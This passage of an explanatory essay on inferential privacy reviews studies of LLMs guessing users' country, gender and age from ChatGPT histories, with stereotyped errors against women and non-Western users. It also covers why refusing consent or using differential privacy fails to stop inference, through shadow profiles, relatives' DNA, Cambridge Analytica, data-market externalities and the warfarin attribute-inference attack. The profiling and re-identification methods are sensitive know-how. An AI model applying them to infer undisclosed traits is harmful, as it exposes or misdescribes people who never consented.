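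Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurate predictions could be if chance in conception and pregnancy were the only obstacle. For the register data, the estimated maximum F1 was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best model scored well below that, so missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance must account for the difference.

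### Stereotypes in donated ChatGPT histories

The Reddit tests described earlier counted only traits that human readers could also guess, so they could not measure how often a model errs about a randomly chosen person. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, come closer to measuring this. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and knew each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described themselves, for example as a single mother, but it is unclear whether they also removed place names. They then had Llama-3.3 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, guess the three traits from what remained.

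They report a weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each group, such as each country, weighted by group size.

| Trait | LLM | Conventional classifier | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model therefore still had plenty to infer from after people's statements about themselves were deleted. For most users whose country or gender it got right, the model made that guess within the first 5% of the history and never changed it.

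The averages hide large differences between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the 360 women, labelling 165 of them as men. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, but there were so few of them that this barely lowered the age score. It identified the right country for 95% of Indian users, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. In 124 cases it named a country outside these four, and 113 of those guesses were the United States or the United Kingdom.

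Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model tended to guess that users who asked technical questions were men, that technically skilled users were Westerners, that users who wrote fluent English were American, and that users interested in current things were young. For example, it placed a user over 45 who asked about 3D modelling software in a younger age bracket. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its guess, but the errors are consistent with these assumptions.

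Much of this looks like a mismatch between populations. Fluent English and an interest in programming may well point to an American among the people who wrote most of the English text on the internet, but not among Nigerian ChatGPT users. The model could not have worked out how common such users are in Nigeria by reasoning better, but knowing that all the volunteers lived in one of four countries would have ruled out all 124 guesses of other countries.

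Some of the errors might remain even with a better model. If a woman asks only about Linux, and two-thirds of the users are men, "man" is the best available guess. Results also varied with the type of data, even for the same model and the same people. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella had search and viewing histories in addition to ChatGPT histories. The F1 for religion was 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. For voting preference, it was 0.52 from ChatGPT histories and 0.29 from YouTube viewing.

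It is unclear how much a stronger model would help. In a preliminary check on 100 guesses per trait, accuracy on age rose from 38% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 51% with Llama-3.3 70B, and accuracy on country rose from 68% to 83%. But the full test used only Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model, so it does not show what the most capable models can do. Those models might infer more, or refuse the request.

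### A teenager who writes formally

Errors of reasoning are easiest to see when the text stays the same and only the model or the instructions change. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The answers run against stereotype, since the teenager wrote the most formal and hedged one and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the writers, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. In a separate condition, they had to estimate the ages without being given options.

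| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Teenager's age right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

OpenAI's models improved from 25% to 63% in about two years and became much less overconfident. But newer models are not always better, since DeepSeek V4 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The last column suggests that the strong models succeeded at matching partly by elimination.

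Adding a one-sentence reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84%. The text had not changed, so the model had been failing to use information it already had. Context could also lower scores, as when Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69% after the researcher truthfully said that the answers came from a community-college biology final.

The study used only three texts, so it measures how consistently models judge these writers but provides little evidence of how often they misjudge people in general. It also doesn't compare the models with humans. A wrong answer isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, because formal writing often does come from older people. Even a guesser with perfect statistics would misjudge some teenagers who write formally, and the study deliberately included one.

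The models' stated confidence would be little help in discarding bad guesses. It was higher for wrong guesses than for right ones in three of the six models, and Claude Fable 5 was the only model in which it was higher for right guesses, though only slightly.

### Who bears the errors

Models guess wrong mainly about people who are unusual for their group. Even an ideal model would do this, because the best guess for any profile is a typical value for people who share it, so its guesses would vary less than the real values. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the errors for eviction, job loss and job training were large for families that experienced these events and small for everyone else. LLMs seem to exaggerate the tendency. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) had six current models guess people's life satisfaction from survey profiles. The guesses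 varied much less than the real answers but largely kept the differences between social groups, which means the models lost much of the variation within groups and described people by stereotype.

Zaman and Garimella distinguish between the harm of exposing people who fit the pattern and the harm of misdescribing people who don't. A male programmer's routine questions reveal his gender to a model almost at once. If a woman asks the same questions, any system that relies on the model's guess may treat her as a man, including one that decides who sees an advertisement for a job, a loan or a flat. A better model could stop misdescribing her, but only by inferring her gender, which she had not disclosed.

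## Why can a person not protect themselves by refusing consent?

If someone refuses to let a company study her data, her refusal keeps only one record out of the reference population. The company can still learn from other people which visible features go with an illness or income level, then use whatever it can see of her to guess hers. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who agree to disclose a trait in effect decide for everyone who shares their more visible features.

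The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A small number had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for purchases that set these women apart, then searched for the same purchases in other customers' records. Target could then flag a pregnant woman who had stayed off the registry if she bought the same things as women who had joined it.

### How few people are enough

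Suppose a company wants to know what share of people with some visible feature have a hidden trait, and the true share is 20%. It asks n people, chosen at random from those with the feature. In 95% of such samples, the estimate will be within a margin e of the truth, where p is the true share:

e = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a margin of one percentage point, this gives

n = 1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.01² ≈ 6,150

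The formula does not include population size. A sample of 6,150 people is about one in 49,000 of a population of 300 million. For a population of 100,000, a correction for small populations lowers the sample needed only to about 5,790. One more refusal makes almost no difference, since losing one person from the sample widens the margin of error by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

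The calculation covers a single rate. If only 1% of the population has the feature, the company must ask about 615,000 random people to find 6,150 who have it, and a model that combines many features needs even more data. But a persuader rarely needs such precision. About 250 people are enough for a margin of five points, which would usually be precise enough for deciding who to send an advertisement to.

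### Volunteers are not a random sample

The formula assumes random selection, but people who consent select themselves. Suppose 20% of the population has the trait, and 5% of them agree to take part, compared with 10% of everyone else. The trait then appears in about 11% of volunteers. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way makes the company more certain of this figure without correcting it.

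A company can sometimes correct for volunteers being unrepresentative of the population. If volunteers resemble the non-volunteers who share their trait status, the company can learn from them how common the feature is among people with and without the trait, take the trait's base rate from a census or health survey, and use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a non-volunteer with the feature is to have the trait. This fails if volunteers and non-volunteers with the same trait status differ. For example, women who join a baby shower registry may shop differently from women who are hiding a pregnancy, and data from more registrants would not show how the second group shops.

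Barocas and Nissenbaum accept this condition, arguing that one person's refusal loses its value as the consenting group approaches a representative sample. Refusal can therefore protect people when most of a distinctive group refuses, but an individual cannot bring that about alone. The protection is also unreliable, because a model can still produce inferences about people missing from its reference population, though these are more often wrong, as they were for many of the Nigerian and Pakistani ChatGPT users described earlier.

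### Shadow profiles

A shadow profile is a file that a platform builds about someone from information other people supply. In 2013, a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, some users then found that Facebook held phone numbers they had never given it. The company had taken them from friends' contact lists.

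Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested whether a platform could even infer the traits of people who had no account. He used archived public data from Friendster, a defunct social network, focusing on its first 20 million users. He knew the order in which people had joined, so he could pick an earlier date, treat everyone who joined later as a non-user, and predict their sexual orientation and relationship status from friends who were already members. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each factor strengthened the effect of the other.

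In an earlier study of the same network, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) measured how accurate such predictions were. Their data covered 3.4 million profiles with 11 million friendships between them. They trained a classifier on members, then used it to predict which of six combinations of sex and sexual orientation applied to each non-user, based only on members' connections. With 60% of people on the network and 90% of those sharing their contacts, the classifier was correct for 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend on the network.

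That is not impressive, since always guessing "heterosexual man" would have done nearly as well in a related test in the same paper, where heterosexual men made up 47% of the people. Among gay men with about a tenth of their friends in the same group, the classifier found 9%, roughly twice their share of the population, and it found more of those with a higher proportion of gay friends. For lesbian women, it did not measurably improve as the network grew.

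Garcia told Science News that he had deliberately kept his predictions weak, and that the work shows platforms could build such profiles, not that they do. The predictions would probably be less accurate for people who never join. Everyone in the Friendster tests eventually joined and made a profile public, so they may have resembled members more than permanent refusers do.

*Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, a later study by Garcia, Goel and colleagues, tested whether a person's location could be predicted before that person joined Twitter. The study used data on 1,017 users, 68,447 of their contacts and 157 million tweets, according to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*. Predictions based on contacts who had shared their address books were far more accurate than a baseline, and the error was smaller for people with more such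 contacts. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), showed that platforms can also use members' friendships and email contacts to infer which non-members know each other.

### What friends' posts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) report in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* that a platform could get 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting a person from that person's contacts alone. From about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most, they estimated how often an ideal program could predict the next word a user would write. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts, they estimated a ceiling of 60.8% using only the contacts' posts and 64.0% when they added the user's own earlier posts. The 95% is the ratio of these two ceilings.

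These figures are upper limits on how well a user's words can be predicted, not the scores of a working program, and they don't measure how well traits can be predicted. Much of the 60.8% also comes from ordinary English and the news of the day. When the researchers replaced the contacts' posts with posts by unrelated people, the ceiling was still 51.2%. Real contacts therefore added 9.6 percentage points, and the user's own posts added another 3.2. Contacts supplied three-quarters of this 12.8-point gain over strangers' posts, which is still a lot to learn about someone without reading anything they wrote.

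The researchers identified each user's contacts from the people that user mentioned, which they could not have done for someone who had never joined. To find that person's contacts, a platform would need contact lists or some other record of who knows whom. It might also make predictions from people who are not the person's friends. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users in which Chen and colleagues predicted a user's behaviour from other users who had appeared in the same places but never interacted with that user. These strangers were generally less informative than friends, but sometimes more informative than a small number of friends.

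### Relatives' DNA

A person who refuses a DNA test can still be identified through relatives who took one, because relatives share DNA. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, analysed data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. A searcher can then build that relative's family tree and look in it for someone of the right age, sex and region.

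A genetic database can include a relative of almost everyone in a population while covering only a small share of it, because people have so many distant cousins. Suppose someone has 200 relatives close enough to match, and each has an independent 2% chance of being in the database. The chance that none of them is there is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population would provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. For Americans of European descent, such a database would hold about 3 million people, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*.

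Erlich's team tried the method on a woman who had given her DNA anonymously to a research project, and identified her within a day through two distant cousins. Practitioners told Science News that the example made the work look too easy, partly because the cousins had already compiled some of the family tree. Adoptions, aliases and unknown fathers often defeat a search. Even so, by 2025 such searches had helped solve more than 1,600 publicized cases of crimes or unidentified remains, and 53 million people had let testing companies share their DNA data in relative-finding databases, according to *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

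Relatives' consent limits police searches of consumer DNA databases. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* notes that only two of these databases allow police searches, and that their customers can opt in to being matched. The person whom the police find through a relative's DNA has no say in this. Refusal also protects some groups better than others, because people of Northern and Western European ancestry are overrepresented in the databases.

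A cousin search is re-identification, since it depends on records of particular relatives. Relatives' DNA can also reveal traits. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) inferred one sibling's genetic variants from another's with 91.9% accuracy. That figure applies to places in the genome where the tested sibling had two copies of the common variant and the rarer one made up at most 20% of copies in the population. If people choose partners without regard to these variants, at least 64% of the population has two copies of the common variant at such places anyway, so the sibling's test adds less than the 91.9% suggests.

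### Cambridge Analytica: collection and inference

Most of the data behind Cambridge Analytica's voter profiles came from people who had not agreed to share it. In 2014, about 270,000 people installed a Facebook app connected to a personality quiz. At the time, Facebook also let apps read information about users' friends, including their Likes. Facebook later estimated that the app's developer may have passed on data about up to 87 million people.

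The quiz answers and Likes were collected, but the friends' personality scores had to be inferred because the friends had never taken the quiz. A rule requiring each friend's permission would have kept their Likes from the firm, and Facebook later stopped apps from taking friends' data in this way. But the firm would still have had the pattern connecting Likes with personality, which came from the quiz-takers. That pattern would have worked on anyone whose Likes the firm could obtain by other means.

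### One person's sale lowers everyone's price

Some economists have proposed paying people for their data, so that anyone who values privacy can hold out for a high price. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show in *Too Much Data* why such a market can fail. A person who sells data also reveals something about similar people, who are not paid for it. This is an externality, a harm that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. Once others have revealed most of what a buyer wants to know about a person, that person has little left to protect and will accept a low price.

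Their model can be illustrated with two people, Ana and Ben, whose traits have a correlation of 0.9. Each would need to be paid $100 to let a buyer learn their trait exactly. Their data are noisy, so if only Ana sells hers, the buyer's squared error about her falls by half and she needs $50. Her sale also reduces the buyer's squared error about Ben by 0.9² / 2, or 40.5%, so he loses $40.50 worth of privacy even though he sold nothing.

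If Ben now sells as well, his data reduce the original error about him by only a further

(1 − 0.405)² / (2 − 0.405) ≈ 0.222

so he will accept $22.20. The same reasoning applies to Ana if she expects Ben to sell. The buyer can then have both people's data for $44.40, less than the $50 it would pay for Ana's alone. Each loses $62.70 worth of privacy and receives $22.20, leaving both of them $40.50 worse off than if neither had sold.

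Neither Ana nor Ben can avoid a loss by refusing alone. If Ben refuses while Ana sells, he is still $40.50 worse off. If both refused, both would keep their privacy, and neither would have a reason to switch to selling at $22.20. But the model assumes that the buyer can bring about the outcome it prefers. For example, it could offer Ana slightly more than $50, which she would accept whatever Ben did, and then offer Ben $22.20.

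The sale can go through even when the lost privacy is worth more than the buyer's gain. Suppose the buyer gains only 60 cents for every dollar of privacy people lose. It would gain about $75 from the two profiles, while Ana and Ben would lose about $125 worth of privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find this kind of loss where people who care a great deal about privacy resemble people who care little. Competition between platforms does not fix the problem and may make it worse. Their result also suggests that people may give data away for almost nothing only because others have already revealed the same information, which undermines the common argument that low prices show people don't value privacy much.

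Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022), in *The economics of social data*, reach a related result for an intermediary that buys consumers' data and resells it to firms. Because each consumer's data helps predict the other consumers, the intermediary can pay less for it. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary can capture the total value of the information. Ana and Ben's correlation of 0.9 is unusually high for two strangers, but a buyer with millions of sellers can combine many weak correlations.

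### When silence is a clue

Refusing to share information can also reveal something about a person. The law professor Scott Peppet applied an old result from economics to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Suppose an insurer has five drivers whose expected yearly costs are $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, but it cannot tell them apart. It charges each the average, $300, and offers anyone who installs a tracking device a price based on their own cost. The two drivers with the lowest costs accept. The insurer now charges the other three their average, $400, so the $300 driver accepts too. That raises the average to $450, and the $400 driver follows. The insurer can then conclude that the one driver who refused has the highest cost.

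These drivers disclosed voluntarily, but each disclosure made it more expensive for the rest to stay silent. The process requires that drivers can cheaply prove what they cost to insure, and that the insurer knows they can. It stalls if many good drivers dislike tracking or have never heard of the offer.

Refusing can reveal information even when unraveling is only partial. In the earlier example of an illness that affects 2% of people, suppose that half of the ill and a tenth of the healthy decline to fill in a health questionnaire. Among 10,000 people, 100 ill and 980 healthy people decline, so 9.3% of those who decline are ill. A healthy person who refuses on principle joins a group with more than four times the usual rate of illness. If half of the healthy people also declined, refusing would reveal nothing about a person's health. People who refuse therefore depend on the choices of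 others, as Ana and Ben do.

### Privacy as a shared problem

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Daniel Solove points out that people rarely read privacy notices, deal with too many companies to manage each one, and cannot foresee what someone will learn by combining their data years later. But he is also wary of laws that overrule people's choices for their own good. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes treating most privacy consent as doubtful and letting it authorize only limited uses of the data.

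Better notices and fewer decisions would address part of Solove's complaint, but not Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument, which holds even if everyone makes a fully informed choice because it concerns what one person's choice does to others. They would keep consent, but they compare it with medical research, where researchers may ask a patient to consent only after a review board has judged that the study is worth its risks. Data processing, they argue, has relied on consent alone.

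The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls this harm a violation of predictive privacy. In his account, it occurs when someone uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person, without that person's knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect people's lives. This can happen even if the person disclosed nothing sensitive. People who share their data because they have nothing to hide also help to expose those who do.

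Privacy law mostly deals with relations between a person and the company that collects their data, which the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen calls vertical relations in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that much of the value and harm of data comes from horizontal relations among people who share relevant features. Giving each person ownership of their own data would not change these horizontal relations, so she favours democratic institutions that decide what data a society collects and for what purposes.

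Both views face a difficulty, because medicine depends on the same relations. Mr. S, the smoker in the earlier example, learns of his cancer risk only because other people took part in studies. If everyone a prediction might be about could veto the research behind it, there would be no such studies. Mühlhoff's condition about harmful decisions and Viljoen's emphasis on purposes both allow such research, but somebody then has to judge which uses are acceptable.

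### Could people refuse when the model is applied?

All of this concerns how the model learns the pattern. To apply it, someone still needs the target's own features, which the target could refuse to share. If nobody can see a person's posts, purchases or contacts, even the best model can only predict the base rate.

Consent at this step can work when one organization holds the features, asks before making the inference, and treats people no worse for saying no. A hospital could ask patients before running a model that estimates their risk of dementia from a brain scan taken for another reason. A patient who declines gets no estimate, even though the model learned what to look for from thousands of other patients' data. Adding noise to a target's data before it leaves their device also acts at this step.

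Refusing consent works less well when the company needs the same data to provide its service. A shop has to know what it is selling, and a chatbot has to read a question to answer it. The customer can permit the service and forbid the inference, but cannot see whether the company complies, so the refusal depends on legal duties and on someone to enforce them. Giving the company less data may not help much either, since a small part of a user's donated ChatGPT history was often enough to reveal their country or gender.

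Refusing consent protects public posts even less, because anyone can copy them and run a model on them without asking. The Reddit comments from which GPT-4 inferred people's traits in 2023 were at least seven years old, and the Friendster profiles still existed after Friendster closed. Their writers could not have given informed consent to an inference that no machine could yet make. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of the privacy risks of LLMs, points out that people who build profiles do not always know in advance which sensitive traits someone's activity will reveal. They therefore may not know what to ask permission for.

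Other people can also supply the features, as they did with the Friendster contacts, the cousins' DNA and the Likes that Cambridge Analytica obtained. In these cases, the person who could refuse consent is not the person the inference is about. Sometimes a platform produces the features itself. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that ordinary LLMs can infer users' private attributes from the advertisements a platform shows them. The users did not write or choose those advertisements. The platform selected them partly based on its own guesses about the users, and anyone who can see the advertisements can infer the traits from them.

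## Why does differential privacy not stop these inferences?

Differential privacy protects people in the reference population by limiting how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's record. Someone whose data is included therefore ends up in nearly the same position as if she had refused to take part. But even if she had refused, a company could still infer her traits from other people's data, so differential privacy does not prevent that inference.

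### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

A mechanism is a randomized procedure that turns data into a published result. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* stresses that the guarantee holds for any individual and any data set, however unusual the person's details are.

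A common way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to the true number. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and the probability of a value x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the average size of the noise. The analyst sets b to the most that one person can change the answer, divided by epsilon. One person can change a count by at most 1, so b = 1/ε. If the true count is c with a person's record and c − 1 without it, the probabilities of publishing some number y in the two cases have the ratio

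e^(−ε|y − c|) / e^(−ε|y − (c − 1)|) ≤ e^ε

because the distances from y to c and from y to c − 1 differ by at most 1.

This noise defeats some attacks. Without it, someone who learned a department's total sick days with and without one employee could subtract one total from the other to find out how many that employee took. According to *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), differential privacy protects against such differencing, against linking anonymous records to named ones, and against finding out whether a person's data is in a data set, but it does not prevent statistical inference.

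### The smoking example

Suppose a study follows 10,000 smokers and 1,500 of them fall ill. The researchers add Laplace noise to the number of ill smokers before publishing it, and the total of 10,000 is already public.

| Epsilon | Average noise in the count | Average shift in the 15% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 10 people | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 100 people | 1 percentage point |

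At epsilon 1, the noise shifts the rate by about 0.01 percentage points. Random variation in which smokers joined the study has a much larger effect, giving the rate a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points.

Mr. S, the 40-year-old smoker from the earlier example, was not in this study. An insurer who reads it will put his risk at 15%, with or without the noise. If he had been in the study and had fallen ill, removing his record would have left 1,499 ill people out of 9,999, or 14.99%, and the insurer would still put his risk at about 15%.

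Epsilon does not limit how far the insurer's opinion of Mr. S can move. Suppose the insurer had believed before the study that only 1% of smokers get this illness. Its odds that Mr. S will fall ill then rise from 1:99 to 15:85, a factor of more than 17, although e^ε is only 2.7. This does not break the guarantee, because the definition compares a study that includes his record with the same study without it, not with a world where no study took place.

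More data makes the noise matter even less. With a million smokers and epsilon at 0.01, the noise still averages 100 people, but it shifts the rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A company with a very large reference population can therefore offer a strong guarantee and lose almost none of its ability to make inferences.

### Why a useful database cannot promise more

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the more ambitious goal that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without access to it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

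To illustrate the problem, they suppose that the height of a woman called Terry Gross is a secret. Someone knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little on its own. Once a database provides that average, the person can work out her height, even if she isn't in the database.

The proof extends this to almost any secret by borrowing a method from encryption. Suppose a database lets its users learn the answers to four yes-or-no questions that they could not have guessed. The answers are 1011, and someone's secret is 0110. A person who knows both strings can compare them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. On its own, 1101 reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would produce it from some set of answers. Anyone who has 1101 and the database can reverse the comparison and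 recover 0110.

Noise in the database does not prevent this attack, because Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes, which can recover the right string from slightly wrong answers. They also show how to extract nearly random digits from answers that are only partly unpredictable. A database that published nothing, or only random noise, would be safe from the attack but useless.

Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", since nobody is likely to have the string 1101. But Cormode (2010) points out in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* that a much more ordinary assumption also makes the inference possible. An observer only has to assume that Terry Gross's height is related to her age, sex and ethnicity in much the same way as other people's heights are, and can then learn that relation from the database. All population-level inference relies on this assumption.

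### Inferring traits from protected data

Cormode tested this with a naive Bayes classifier. For a person with visible features t₁ to tₘ, it picks the value s of the hidden trait that maximizes

P(s) × P(t₁ | s) × … × P(tₘ | s)

The classifier can estimate all these probabilities from simple counts, such as how many married people in the data work more than 40 hours a week. Each person affects only a few counts, so differential privacy requires little noise. Cormode added this noise, then trained classifiers to guess people's occupation, marital status or income from other facts about them. The two data sets covered 30,718 adults from a census-like survey and 10,108 people from a 1997 survey of internet users.

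The attack's accuracy fell only gradually as he lowered epsilon. Even at 0.01, far stricter than the 0.1 to 1 that earlier work had used, the attack on the census-like data kept what he calls non-trivial accuracy. The attack was also about as accurate for people whose records he had left out as for those whose records had produced the counts.

The classifier's confidence often indicated which of its guesses were likely to be right. Its confidence was above 80% for the marital status of roughly a quarter of the people in the census-like survey, but for the occupation of only around 1%. Accuracy on these confident guesses reached 85% in some cases. A persuader who can choose whom to contact could use only those guesses.

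The same issue caused a public dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested a trial version of the system, which the Bureau had applied to the 2010 census, in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*. They used the surname-and-address method described earlier to predict the race of registered voters, including about 5.8 million in North Carolina, where voter files record race and the predictions could be checked. Predictions based on the protected data were about as accurate overall as those based on the original 2010 data.

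Their main concern was how the noise affects the drawing of electoral districts. The noise moved between 18 and 33 people across the boundary of an average precinct, depending on epsilon, and changed many predictions about individual voters. In a reanalysis of a voting rights case about a New York school board, predictions based on the protected data identified too few voters as members of minorities. Individual predictions can change without lowering overall accuracy if most of the changes are for voters the method was already unsure about. Changing guesses from 51% to 49% makes the method wrong about some people it had right, and right about others it had wrong.

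Kenny and colleagues also concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally, since it still allowed these predictions. Ten researchers, including several who had helped develop differential privacy, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system had worked as intended, because it preserved the statistical pattern while protecting the people who had answered the census. They noted that the Bureau's older method had been roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

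The trial data is weak evidence about strict privacy guarantees because its two versions had epsilons of 4.5 and 12.2. These allow one record to change the probability of a result by factors of up to 90 and about 200,000, respectively. Cormode's experiment is better evidence, since his classifiers worked at much smaller epsilons.

### The warfarin study

Noise can hide a pattern if the data set is small enough. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons. Too low a dose may not prevent a stroke, and too high a dose can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Researchers had published models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, height and other facts.

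Fredrikson and colleagues used such a model to infer patients' genes from their doses. For a patient whose dose and background they knew, they tried each possible variant of a gene, checked how well the model's predicted dose matched the real one, and weighted the variants by how common they were. The method identified the variant of one gene in up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% without the model. It was about 4% more accurate for patients whose records had trained the model than for others. A patient who stayed out of the data could have avoided only that 4% advantage, because the rest of the improvement came from the general relation between genes and dose.

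When the researchers trained the model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 or less, they could no longer predict the gene accurately, and the difference between the two groups of patients disappeared. But the model also chose worse doses. In simulated clinical trials with an epsilon of 5 or less, patients' risk of death or other serious harm was up to 26% higher than with the usual practice of giving everyone the same starting dose. With a larger epsilon, the doses improved, but the researchers could predict the gene again.

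The training data covered only 2,644 patients, so the noise was large relative to the pattern. More patients or better methods would make the private model safer to use, but they would probably also restore the inference, since doctors and attackers rely on the same relation between genes and dose. Fredrikson and colleagues hoped that future methods might better balance privacy and usefulness, and suggested restricting access to the model where the two are fundamentally opposed.

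Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, answered this kind of criticism in blog posts that *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) summarizes. He argued that preventing all inferences about people would keep them from using data and hold back science. He suggested that perhaps people should expect privacy for the data they own but not for all data about them. On that view, a patient owns their genetic test but not the relation between genes and warfarin doses. McSherry called the broader protection "forgettability" and challenged its supporters to show that it is a form of privacy.

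### Attribute inference as imputation

The warfarin attack is an example of attribute inference, which uses a trained model to guess a hidden fact in a person's record. Jayaraman and Evans asked how much of the success of such attacks comes from the model having been trained on that record. They compared the attacks with imputation, which guesses the fact from other people's data without access to the model. Attackers who could only query the model rarely did better than imputation. Those who could inspect its inner workings did better when they had little data, but they still extracted the general pattern.

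Two attempts at defence support this conclusion. In the first, the researchers identified the hospital patients whose Hispanic ethnicity was most exposed by access to the model, about 39 people in an average run. They then deleted those patients' records, as if the patients had refused consent, and retrained the model. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and so were about 11 patients who had not been exposed before.

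The second defence was to train the models with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1. When the attacker had 5,000 records for reference, the attack on the inner workings of the hospital model picked out 100 likely Hispanic patients and was right about 49 of them, compared with 48 in a group of patients who had not been in the training data. Being in the training data therefore made almost no difference, as differential privacy guarantees, but the defence did not reduce the inference. On census data, where the attack looked for Asian people, its success rate rose from 85% to 88%. This change was within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that the defence worked. The researchers suspect that the noise strengthened the relation between some of the model's internal signals and race.

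### Is statistical inference a privacy violation?

The ten researchers in the census dispute argue that if concluding from Mr. S's smoking that he has a raised cancer risk violated his privacy, then science itself would be a privacy attack. The conclusion rests on a fact about smokers in general, and it would change if he turned out not to smoke. A definition of privacy that forbade such conclusions would also give data holders a duty they could not meet. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) similarly argues that if a model has learned a relation that holds across a population, its creator cannot prevent inferences about people outside the training data.

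Critics reply that the harm to the target is the same whatever the inference is called. Cormode points out that an attacker who now knows someone's private information with high confidence does not care whether that person took part in the study. Jayaraman and Evans say that the person harmed does not care either. Cormode also disputes that anyone could have found the pattern themselves. An attacker would not spend millions of dollars on a genetic study to learn about one person, but can use the published results of somebody else's for free.

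The two sides agree on the facts and on what differential privacy guarantees, but they disagree about whether privacy concerns what happens to people because they shared their data or what others come to know about them. A hospital asking patients to join a study can only promise the first kind of protection. Differential privacy lets it keep that promise, but the promise doesn't cover Mr. S, who never joined the study.

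Whether the pattern was already public also matters. Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk if anyone could make the same inferences without it. People already know that smoking causes cancer, so another model that has learned this does Mr. S no further harm. But if a company has privately found that certain purchases predict pregnancy, releasing a model that contains this finding would let other companies predict pregnancy too. The argument that inference is just science is much weaker when only one company knows the result and uses it to target advertisements.

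### Stronger guarantees and their cost

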